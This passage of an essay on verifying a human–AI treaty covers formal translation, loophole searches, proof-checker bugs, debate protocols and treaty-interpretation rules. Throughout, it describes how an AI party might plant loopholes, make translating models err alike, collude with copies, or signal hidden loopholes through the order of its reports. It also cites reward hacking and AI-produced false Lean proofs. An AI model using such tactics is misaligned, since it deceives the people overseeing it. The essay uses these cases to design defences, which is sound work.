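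The method may be more useful to negotiators when the two languages disagree. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't specify the result when the word to be rotated is empty. Of the 22 usable specifications in ordinary logic, 13 gave "true" in that case and only two gave "false", the main alternative. In one of the new languages, eight of ten gave "false", while in the other all ten gave "true". A vote among the ordinary-logic specifications would have hidden the question. The disagreement between the new languages gave the user a specific case to decide, as with the two bursts around midnight.

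### Amazon's redundant formalization

Amazon already sells a service that uses repeated formalization. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it checks statements against an organization's written policy. Language models first turn the policy into logic, with optional human guidance. When a new statement arrives, the service formalizes it several times, checks whether the versions are equivalent, and then tests the statement against the policy. In the company's benchmarks, soundness exceeded 99%, meaning the service almost never approved a statement it should have rejected.

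That is far better than the contrapuntal results, but the task is easier. The service repeatedly formalizes the short statement, while the policy is already in logic. The policy corresponds to the text of a treaty, which is the part the human side most needs to check. A customer can also correct a policy after a bad result, whereas an AI party that found a loophole might use it before anyone noticed.

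### The Collatz "disproof"

Honest errors may coincide by accident, but an adversary can look for a way to make several checks fail at once. Two proof checkers for Lean failed in this way in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture, which is unsolved, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI help. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written by another programmer in another language.

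Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explained the cause in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The two checkers had unrelated bugs. When Lean's kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it didn't check one of the expressions. The older nanoda did check that expression, but failed to verify a name inside it. The proof put an expression that nanoda would wrongly accept in the position the kernel didn't check.

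The kernel bug could also get past Comparator, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Lean's developers fixed the kernel within hours of the report, and nanoda's developer had fixed the other bug a week earlier. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar knew about the bug and playfully used it to launch his company, and anyone who reviewed the proof could find the trick.

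Adding proof checkers helps against an adversary, but much less than it helps against random errors. If each of two checkers randomly and independently accepts one in a million faulty proofs, both will accept the same one only once in a trillion times. An adversary chooses which proof to submit, so it needs a usable bug in each checker and one proof that triggers both. If each checker has a 20% chance of containing a bug the adversary can find, and the bugs are independent, the chance that both do is 4%. With three checkers, the chance that all do is 0.8%.

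Additional checkers help even less if they share code. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had adapted that part of the kernel's code. In August, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug and reported that nanoda had also accepted the false proof, though they believed lean4lean was unaffected. They fixed a third bug that month. An OpenAI agent had produced two false proofs using it, and nanoda rejected both. No single second checker would have caught all three bugs.

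Just as a drafter can try out loopholes on its own copy of claimcheck, an AI party could attack a comparison of formal texts by trying out wordings of the prose on the models likely to translate it. It could then propose a wording that leads them all to make the same mistake in its favor. Every team could translate the prose honestly, and the solver would correctly prove their texts equivalent. The human side should therefore write the prose itself, as well as choosing its models late.

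### Copies and real diversity

If the supposedly separate drafters are copies of one AI system, their agreement is very weak evidence that the formalization is correct. They will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they share a goal, they can plant the same loophole without exchanging a message. Each copy only has to work out which loophole it would choose and expect the others to choose the same one. Different instructions or random settings may change the wording of their texts without changing the copies' goals.

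Separate languages don't solve this problem. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which one person wrote the specifications in three languages, and they call the independence of those specifications "syntactic only". Contrapuntal languages can make an honest model less likely to repeat an error. But if one of the seeds contains a loophole, both languages can express it, and a dishonest model can deliberately write it in both.

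Using models from several developers is better, provided that auditors measure how different the models are. Auditors who looked only at names would have judged the Google and Writer models independent. To measure the difference, auditors can give each model clauses with known meanings, including some with traps such as an empty council, and compare the mistakes. A model that recognizes the test could still behave differently on the treaty.

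A team of people working without AI probably adds more to the comparison than another model does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. But forecasting is a different task from formalization, and the 27 programs show that people also make the same mistakes as one another. Mixing professions may help, because a hardware engineer is more likely to ask what the meter counts, and a lawyer is more likely to ask what happens to a consent when a member resigns. A team working without AI can't formalize 500 clauses quickly, so it should start with the definitions.

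Drafters with opposed interests provide another kind of diversity. The AI party could write one version of the limits and the human side another. A loophole that benefits the AI party would then usually appear as a difference between the two versions, because the human drafters have no reason to include it. But they might include one by accident. If the AI party expects them to forget the case of the empty council, it can leave the same gap in its own version, and the solver will find the two texts equivalent.

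## Having opponents search the text for loopholes

Opponents read the draft as a hostile lawyer would, looking for something it allows that the negotiators would never have accepted. They can do this with a single text, whereas comparing versions written by several teams exposes a gap only if at least one team avoided it.

This review suits a human side that reads logic poorly, because recognizing a loophole takes much less skill than finding one. The finder may have to combine definitions from three distant parts of the text, but the result is one concrete case, and a council member can decide whether the treaty should allow it.

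### One old signature

An earlier version of the computing clause let the AI party use extra computing in the morning and collect the consents in the evening. Suppose the drafter corrects this by requiring signatures to come first:

> consented(m, d) := ∃e. e < d ∧ signed(m, e)

The sign := introduces a definition, and signed(m, e) means that member m signed a consent on day e. A member has therefore consented for day d if they signed on any earlier day. An opponent submits this history, for a council of seven whose membership never changes:

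| Day | What the members do | Units used | Formal text | What the negotiators meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All seven sign a consent for one job on day 2 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | Nothing | 1,200 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 400 | Three members object in writing | 50,000 | Allowed | Forbidden |

On day 400 the formula is true because every member signed on day 1, and 1 < 400. The same reasoning applies on any later day, so one signature from each member permits unlimited use until somebody new joins the council.

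The drafter may have meant no harm. In English, "has consented" can refer to consent given long ago, and a back-translation such as "every member signed a consent on an earlier day" sounds much like the prose. The drafter can repair the definition by requiring each signature to state the day it covers. An opponent should then search the new version, which still sets no upper limit on what a consent permits.

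A program can evaluate the formula to check whether the text allows the use on day 400, so nobody has to take the opponent's word for it. People decide only whether the agreement forbids that use.

### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search lowers the chance of a loophole but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of 50 clauses, the chance of at least one accidental loophole was 64%. Suppose opponents would find a loophole 80% of the time if there were any. After they have searched and found nothing, the chance that the text contains one is still:

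> (0.64 × 0.2) ÷ (0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36) ≈ 0.26

Two opponents who work separately can estimate how many loopholes they have both missed by comparing their lists. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, then the second opponent found half of the first one's loopholes and probably about half of all of them. That suggests a total of about 20. The two have found 16, which would leave about four. But opponents who use similar models will tend to find the same easy loopholes, and the estimate will then be too low.

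Reviewers may suspect a fault without being able to show a concrete case of it, as with the possible trapdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. A reward limited to concrete cases would have paid that generator's critics nothing. Reviewers therefore need a way to report an unexplained choice, which the drafter then has to justify or replace.

### Paying for loopholes

The human side could offer a public bounty for each loophole, or hire reviewers and pay them only for the loopholes it confirms. A bounty attracts people the delegation would not have thought to hire, but nobody can predict who will respond or how hard they will look. Hired reviewers can start earlier and see confidential drafts. Paying them per loophole gives them a reason to keep looking, whereas with a fixed fee they would earn the same by approving the text.

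However, a reviewer paid for accepted objections gains as much from a persuasive false objection as from a true one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with AI systems at Google DeepMind, as described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model to play both a solver that answers mathematics questions and a critic that argues the answer is wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and the critic's reward was the share of those judgments that went against the solver. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

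The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words, and the critic became useful. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers. The judge also remained reliable for much longer. But the researchers note that a word limit can keep a critic from explaining a complicated fault properly.

For a treaty, the delegation could limit the length of the explanation but not of the case, since a program evaluates the case and its length doesn't affect the result. Rhetoric can then affect only the judgment of what the prose forbids.

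Reviewers could also sell their silence. If a loophole is worth more to the AI party than the bounty, the AI party can outbid the humans for it. Using several reviewers who don't know one another makes bribery harder. If five others each have a 50% chance of finding the same loophole independently, the chance that they all miss it is only about 3%, so bribing one reviewer probably wouldn't keep it hidden.

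### A rival AI as critic

An AI system from another developer could search far more combinations of clauses for loopholes than people can. Whether its objections help depends on the judge as well as the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The stronger model solved programming or logic puzzles, a second copy said whether it agreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct.

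In three pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's combined score for recognizing right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points over letting the solver argue alone. The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less for itself once a critic had spoken.

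The most useful objections were concrete, such as an input on which the program gave a wrong answer. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a low-effort procedure for a treaty, which consists of testing the critic on texts with known faults, asking it for one independent critique that includes a concrete example, and having somebody check the example.

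### Debate before a human judge

A single case can show that a clause is too loose, but it can't settle some other questions about a treaty. Suppose the delegation asks whether the council could stop the AI party in time, whatever the AI party did. If an opponent names a bad action, the drafter may be able to name a response that stops it, and the opponent may then have an answer to that response.

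*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate between two AI systems to answer questions like this. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal borrows from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can handle problems in the class NP, where a short solution is easy to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes questions about long sequences of moves and replies, such as the one about the council.

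The original paper tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A classifier that could see only six pixels of each image classified 59.4% of them correctly, and its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

People also seem to gain from debate, though not enough to rely on it alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life, with 507 people as judges across five experiments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

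| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who heard one adviser argue for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with a weighted vote, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The result for one adviser counts against any plan in which the AI party explains its own draft to the council. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance, but debate gave weaker AI judges no reliable benefit. Deliberation among similar judges was also risky, because those who began in a correct minority gave up their view more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Diverse panels showed the reverse. Council members should therefore record their own rulings before they discuss a case.

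Skilled arguers can sway human judges whether or not their claims are true. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and then chose who they thought was the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to influence how people read the rest. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. They helped the side accusing an innocent suspect as well as the side accusing the culprit. The study was too small to establish the effect of any one trick. The researchers also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

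### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can also hide a false step in a long argument. Suppose the drafter claims that a treaty has no loopholes and splits this claim into hundreds of subclaims about how the clauses interact. The opponent may be sure that one of them is false but unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

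Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover, here the drafter, splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, here the opponent, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two then debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question simple enough for a human judge.

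The estimator wins if the prover can't identify a wrong probability. It can therefore defeat a tangled argument by giving many of its steps low probabilities, without locating the false one. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover that uses a comparable amount of computation.

This method also rejects some correct arguments, because it accepts only stable ones, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their subclaims. A claim that a whole treaty has no loopholes may fail this test. If it rests on 200 independent subclaims, its probability is about 0.82 when each subclaim has a probability of 0.999, but only 0.13 when each has a probability of 0.99. No human reviewer can reliably tell 99% confidence from 99.9%. A drafter would do better to defend a few clauses at a time, or to replace as many subclaims as possible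 with machine-checked proofs.

An early version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one subclaim is given others, and this made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found the error and restated the definition in terms of each subclaim's separate probability.

### Code that hides its faults

The Underhanded C Contest is a public contest that rewards programmers for code that looks innocent to reviewers but misbehaves. The 2015 task was about a disarmament treaty. The program was supposed to compare an object's radiation with a reference to confirm that a country was destroying real warheads, and contestants had to write it so that the country could pass off fakes.

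Linus Åkesson won with 66 lines of code, published in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016). One line in a separate file redefines a type of number to take up eight bytes. Part of the program uses this definition, and another part uses the standard four-byte one. The second part therefore reads every number as two meaningless ones and, as The Register (2016) explains, processes only the first half of the data, so a fake with very little fissile material can pass. A reviewer who reads either part alone sees ordinary code, just as an auditor might read the computing clause and miss a narrow definition of *AIParty* 138 pages later.

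About a third of the 40-odd entries relied on a different trick, according to the organiser's *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016). Dividing zero by zero gives "not a number", and any comparison with that value counts as false. If the program rejects an object only when its score is below a threshold, an object without a valid score passes. The judges ranked most of these entries lower, partly because experienced C programmers notice an unchecked division. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so a treaty text could contain a similar fault that looks less suspicious.

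Knowing that a fault exists doesn't always help people find it. For *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), David Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses examined entries to a 2004 contest in miscounting votes. The organisers had published a summary of each trick, but four of the summaries were wrong, misleading or about code that wasn't there. Wheeler is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because many tricks exploit a small number of known weaknesses and simple rules would block them. Several of these rules would suit a treaty text:

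- Never use one name for two things.
- Put the text through a standard formatter that the drafter doesn't control.
- Ban characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Greek capital A.
- Treat explanatory comments as part of the attack surface, since a judge in another contest admitted to skipping code with a good comment above it.

Winning entries show what a skilled author can hide, but not how often reviewers would miss it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the contest's sponsor, said in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges for Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that arms control had no agreed standards for reviewing such code at the time.

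### Stress tests of published rules

Opponents can also search the prose for loopholes. The closest large-scale example is a test of model specifications, the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had AI systems write more than 300,000 requests that each force a choice between values that can conflict. They gave the requests to 12 models and measured how much their answers differed.

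Divergence between models was a good guide to faults in the rules. The researchers used three AI evaluators to check five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The evaluators flagged all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where the models behaved alike. Some of these scenarios revealed a contradiction in the specification. If a user asks for risky information that could have a legitimate research use, answering may break the safety rules, and refusing may break the instruction to assume good intentions.

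Any two evaluators agreed on a verdict only 68–77% of the time, mostly because they read the rules differently. In one case, a model had helped a parent plan a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One evaluator found no false statement in the plan, while another considered the omission itself a breach of factual accuracy.

A delegation could do the same with its prose text by asking several AI systems to act as the AI party in situations where two clauses conflict. This should expose vague wording such as "free to refuse", but not a loophole that all the systems overlook or interpret the same way.

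Reviewers also have to decide which objections matter, and current models may be poor at this. The closest evidence is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had already decided which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, the best result for any model, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

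For comparison, the researchers estimate that another expert would agree 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs they measured more directly. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little computation. Agreement between experts rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and the researchers kept only confident judgements. AI reviewers can therefore supply the cases, but people should probably rank them.

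### A bet on a flawed Lean proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256, payable to charity, on whether such review will hold up in mathematics. The bet is that within a year somebody will publish an AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator but is flawed, and that the flaw will go undetected for at least 48 hours while at least two experienced Lean programmers examine the proof. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

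The specialist who expects this to happen has worked in formal methods and computer security. He argues that AI companies will increasingly train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training has consistently produced models that cheat. As models improve, some of their tricks should get past a quick expert review. He has also learned from security work not to assume that anyone has thought of every attack, since some attacks exploit the physics of the chip.

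His opponent writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. He also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will spot the result quickly. Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that passes one inspection often fails another. For example, the false definition in the Collatz "disproof" causes an error when somebody writes it as ordinary Lean code. Tampering with how Lean reads a file requires distinctive commands, which reviewers can find with a text search. He worries more about a small trick inside an enormous proof, since AI systems can produce 100 million lines.

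Most of his reasons concern attacks on Lean itself. He concedes that he has said little about mistakes in the trusted statement, where a treaty's loopholes would be. Writing the bad definition out again would not reveal the stale-consent fault, because the definition is valid Lean.

Both specialists recommend being as suspicious of formal definitions as mathematicians are of new axioms. Just as Lean lists the axioms a theorem depends on, a treaty's auditors could list every definition each clause depends on. They would record who wrote each definition, why the treaty needs it and which cases have been decided under it. Drafters would then have to justify any definition they wanted to add.

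### When a reviewer might side with the drafter

An AI reviewer could find a loophole and keep quiet. It has a motive if it is a copy of the AI party, if it expects looser limits to benefit AI systems generally, or if the AI party can reward it later.

Opposed rewards can make even copies of one model work against each other. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and the critic were the same model, and each gained what the other lost. When the researchers gave the model instructions meant to make it misbehave, the training rewards overrode them. But instructions in a prompt are a weak substitute for goals the model already has, and a reviewer could gain far more from the treaty itself than from a bounty for finding loopholes.

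A reviewer can also hide a message in an honest report. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate transcript can reveal information it shouldn't even when the debaters tell the truth and obey the rules. A reviewer might report five real but minor loopholes and use their order to signal to the AI party which major one it left out. To prevent this, auditors can withhold the reports from the AI party and send it only the corrected text.

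If several AI reviewers all fail to report a loophole, that doesn't prove they colluded, since honest models make many of the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even mixing model families doesn't make the reviewers' errors independent.

Unlike shared error, collusion should make a reviewer miss more faults that help the AI party than faults that hurt it. Auditors can test for this by planting faults in matched pairs. In one copy of the treaty, an old consent permits extra computing forever, which helps the AI party. In another, an old refusal blocks extra computing forever, which hurts it. Because the logic is nearly the same, an honest reviewer should miss both about equally often. Suppose a reviewer misses 12 of 40 faults that help the AI party and only 3 of 40 that hurt it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about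 once in 100 such tests.

Auditors can also give the same text to two copies of a reviewer, telling one that the AI party drafted it and the other that a human team did. If the reviewer finds fewer faults when told the AI party drafted the text, it is biased, whether or not anyone intended it. Neither test catches a reviewer that reports every loophole except the one worth the risk of hiding, so at least some of the paid opponents should be people who search without AI help.

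## Settling which text governs, and correcting it after signature

A treaty may enter into force with a loophole even after opponents have searched it thoroughly, and people may notice the loophole only when the AI party uses it. The parties should therefore decide before they sign which text prevails if the prose and the formal text disagree, and how to correct errors found later in either.

### Which text prevails

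If the formal text counts by calendar date, the AI party has an accepted proof that the two bursts of 1,000 units on either side of midnight were compliant, even if the negotiators meant to count over any 24-hour period.

If the prose governs, an arbiter decides what "a day" meant, and the AI party may have broken the treaty despite its proof, which is then only evidence. The human side is better protected against loopholes, but it has to trust an arbiter where it had hoped to trust a small program. The AI party also takes a risk, because a council that regrets the agreement can look for a reading of "use" that makes last year's conduct a breach, and no proof protects against that.

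If the formal text governs, the proof settles this dispute and disputes over every other loophole, including consents that never expire. The human side then depends entirely on its audit to find loopholes.

The parties can also make both texts authentic, meaning equally binding, and require conduct to satisfy both. Let *F* be what the formal text allows and *T* what an arbiter would take the prose to allow. The AI party may then do only what lies in

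> F ∩ T

which is the overlap of the two. Its proof shows that its program stays within *F*, but not that it stays within *T*.

| Governing text | The two bursts around midnight | What an accepted proof settles | Who bears a drafting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | The arbiter decides | Nothing finally | Whoever loses before the arbiter |
| Formal text | Allowed | Everything | People if the text is too loose, the AI party if it is too strict |
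| Both | The arbiter can forbid them | Compliance with one of the two texts | Mostly the AI party, since either text can stop it |

A compromise is to let an accepted proof protect the AI party for what it has already done, and to have the arbiter's reading of the prose bind it from the day of the ruling. The AI party can then rely on the formal text without fear of punishment. But it can also use each loophole once without penalty, and a single job of 50,000 units might be all it wanted. Where one breach could do lasting harm, the prose should govern from the start, and the AI party should be able to ask the arbiter for a ruling before it acts.

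### When The DAO's code stopped governing

The founders of The DAO, an investment fund drained in a 2016 attack, had chosen to let the formal text govern. Their published terms stated that the fund's code set out the whole agreement and that no other document could change it. But the code paid out an investor's share before reducing that investor's balance, so the attacker's program could claim the same share repeatedly. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the code allowed this and that the money was therefore rightfully theirs.

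That was a good argument on the founders' own terms. Most of Ethereum's users still chose to return the money, but a minority thought this broke the promise that code would govern and kept the original blockchain running as Ethereum Classic.

An AI party has to allow for such an override. The human side has to worry about the reverse case, in which the text has a damaging loophole and people can no longer override it.

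Ethereum's users also had time to act, because the code locked the withdrawn money in a separate fund for about four weeks. A treaty could include such a delay on purpose. For example, the metering program could publish any request for more than 1,000 units, then wait a week before granting it.

### Rules that states use

States have long dealt with treaties written in several languages. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers only agreements between states, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a treaty with an AI party, but negotiators could adopt its rules or learn from their gaps.

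Under Article 31, a reader interprets a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The parties' later practice also counts if it shows they agree on a meaning. If the council ignores bursts around midnight for a year, the AI party can argue that both sides have accepted calendar days. Article 31 also lets the parties give a term a special meaning, so they could apply the formal definition of "use" to the prose, but any loophole in the definition would then apply there too.

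Article 32 lets a reader consult the negotiating record to confirm a meaning, or to find one when the text is unclear or leads to an absurd result. The cases council members decided during the audit would be valuable here because they show what people thought the clause allowed before a dispute gave anyone a reason to prefer one reading.

Under Article 33, texts in different languages have equal authority unless the parties choose one to prevail. A reader presumes that they mean the same thing and, if a difference remains, adopts the meaning that best reconciles them. This suits texts in two natural languages, since both are open to some interpretation. An arbiter who tried to reconcile prose with a formula, which has only one meaning, would probably stretch the prose to fit. Negotiators who make both the prose and the formula authentic therefore need their own rule for resolving conflicts.

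The Convention offers less help with loopholes after signature:

- **Error (Article 48).** A state can withdraw its consent if it was wrong about a fact essential to that consent, such as whether the meter covered every processor. It can't do so if it had warning of the mistake. An audit report that questioned the definition of *AIParty* would count as a warning if the delegation signed anyway.
- **Fraud (Article 49).** A state can withdraw its consent if another party's fraud led it to sign. This might cover a planted loophole, but people would have to prove the deceit, and a drafter that merely left its lucky mistakes uncorrected would leave little evidence.
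- **Correction (Article 79).** Mistakes of wording alone belong here. If all parties agree that the text contains an error, they correct it, and the correction applies from the beginning unless they decide otherwise. If one of them objects, the text stays as it is.

The party that benefits from a mistake can block its correction. The procedure for contesting a treaty's validity is also slow. After an objection, the parties have 12 months to find a solution before either can request conciliation. The conciliators then have another year to report, and in most disputes their report is not binding.

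### Two treaties with two meanings

In 1840 the British Crown sought Māori consent to a government in New Zealand. Its representatives drafted a treaty in English, and the missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated it into Māori. According to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, Māori gave the Crown all the rights and powers of sovereignty in the English version. In the Māori version they gave it *kawanatanga*, or governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, the unqualified exercise of chieftainship over their lands.

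The Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* notes that "sovereignty" had no direct Māori equivalent. Māori knew the word *kawanatanga* from the New Testament, in connection with figures such as Pontius Pilate, and from the governor of New South Wales. More than 500 Māori signed the treaty, only 39 of them on a sheet with the English text.

The translator may not have been neutral. The history website NZHistory suggests that Williams may have chosen certain words to gain Māori agreement, because he believed British rule would be best for them. It adds that his spoken explanation may have mattered more than the differences between the written texts. Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* says that the people who explained the treaty emphasised British protection and played down the transfer of authority. An AI party that presented its own formal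 text to the council could do the same, even if the text contained nothing false.

The Amharic and Italian versions of the Treaty of Wuchale, which Italy and Ethiopia signed in 1889, used different verbs in Article 17. In the Amharic version, Emperor Menelik II *could* use the Italian government in his dealings with other powers, while in the Italian version he *consented* to use it. Italy told the European powers that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Both parties had declared in another article that the two versions agreed perfectly and were equally official. Menelik renounced the treaty in 1893. Italy invaded, Ethiopia won the decisive battle at Adwa in 1896, and the peace treaty annulled Wuchale.

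Menelik's reading prevailed because he had an army that could defend it. Māori had no tribunal to rule on the two texts until New Zealand's *Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975*, which acknowledges that the texts differ and gives the Waitangi Tribunal exclusive authority, for the purposes of the Act, to determine what they mean. But for most claims the Tribunal can only recommend that the Crown act, and a government minister recommends who is appointed to it.

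In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal found that Māori had not ceded sovereignty (Morrison and Huygens, *Explainer the significance of the Treaty of Waitangi*). The courts and the Tribunal have nevertheless ruled that the Crown has the right to govern, subject to protecting Māori interests. Many Māori reject this position.

### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

*Contra proferentem* is the rule that ambiguity counts against the drafter. US courts developed a related rule for treaties with Native nations. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the Supreme Court reasoned that the United States had written these treaties in its own language, with skilled negotiators and its own interpreters. It concluded that courts should read the words as the Native signatories would naturally have understood them, not as trained lawyers would.

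The Waitangi Tribunal adopted this approach in one of its earliest reports, and the anthropologist Anne Salmond invoked contra proferentem in Newsroom's *Dame Anne Salmond on Treaty referendum* (2023). In *The contra proferentem rule in the reports of the Waitangi Tribunal* (2014), Suter objects that the rule doesn't fit. In Suter's view, the Māori text is essentially the treaty itself and should be read in the setting in which Māori heard and debated it, so the Tribunal doesn't need to choose between two readings of an English bargain.

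These are different rules, and a human–AI treaty could use both. Contra proferentem depends on who wrote a clause, so the delegation needs a record of the drafting. The American rule depends on what the weaker side understood, and the predictions that signatories wrote down before anyone ran the test cases would be direct evidence of that.

Reading ambiguity against the drafter changes what an interested drafter gains by leaving a term vague. In the earlier model, with four equally plausible readings, the human side gets 0.2 on average if the AI party chooses and 0.8 if people do. Suppose the AI party obeys an unfavourable ruling with probability r. A vague term is then worth this much to the human side:

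> 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r

A neutral definition is worth 0.5 to the AI party. If r is above one half, the AI party does worse with a vague term than with a neutral definition, so it has a reason to settle the meaning before signature, while people can still refuse. If r is below one half, it does better with the vague term despite the rule, and if r is zero, the rule has no effect.

The rule also needs two adjustments. First, the treaty would have to extend it to differences between the formula and the prose, because a formula has only one meaning and a party that drafts in logic never leaves an ambiguity to count against it. Second, a party that had warning of an ambiguity should lose the benefit of the rule, as with errors under the Vienna Convention. Otherwise the human side might notice an ambiguity in the AI party's draft and keep quiet, expecting to win the dispute later.

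### An arbiter the AI party will obey

A generous reading of a treaty gives little protection against a party that can set the treaty aside, as American history shows. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche required three quarters of their adult men to sign any further cession of land. Congress later took the land although tribal members said that too few men had signed and that negotiators had obtained some signatures by fraud. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty anyway.

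For the computing clause, the parties can write obedience into the formula. Let suspended(d) mean that the arbiter has suspended the consent exception for day d, and let ¬ mean "not":

> ∀d. use(d) ≤ 1000 ∨ ((∀m ∈ Council. consented(m, d)) ∧ ¬suspended(d))

The AI party now has to prove that its metering program stops granting extra computing whenever the arbiter's signed order is on record, so nobody has to persuade it to comply after a ruling it dislikes. This still works only if the meter is the only route to the processors, and the formula still requires the same minimum council size as before.

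An AI system could also help interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. These agents would be tools of the states, not parties to the treaty, but they would face similar problems of interpretation. Unlike a neutral judge, who looks for the best reading, a lawyer for one side looks for a favourable reading that is still defensible. An AI system that is skilled enough might defend a bad reading so well that human reviewers could not find the flaw.

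The article recommends stating a treaty's aims clearly, because a bare list of limits invites loopholes. It also warns about using the parties' later practice as evidence of what the treaty means, since somebody could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. The agents could therefore rely only on authenticated records. A human tribunal would have final authority and could rule on hypothetical cases before they arise. But a tribunal can drift from what the parties intended, and the parties may then abandon the treaty.

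### Gaps that nobody foresaw

No contract covers every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) applies this idea from economics to AI, comparing the goals that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. If an employer tells a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, although nobody mentioned vases. Shared norms and, if necessary, courts supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

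A formal text doesn't show where its gaps are. When prose fails to address a situation, people argue about it, which at least alerts them to the problem. Under a formula, every situation its terms can describe is either allowed or forbidden, including those nobody considered, and anything no clause forbids is allowed.

In two 2026 experiments, AI agents negotiated contracts with each other. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model played a board game in which each needed coloured chips from the other to move. Before play, they agreed by chat which squares each would supply chips for. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into structured data, both players approved it, and the game enforced it automatically. In another, the conversation was the contract, and the judge reread it every turn.

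On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished this often, averaged over six models:

| Contract | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| Code | 79% |
| None | 61% |
| Prose | 46% |

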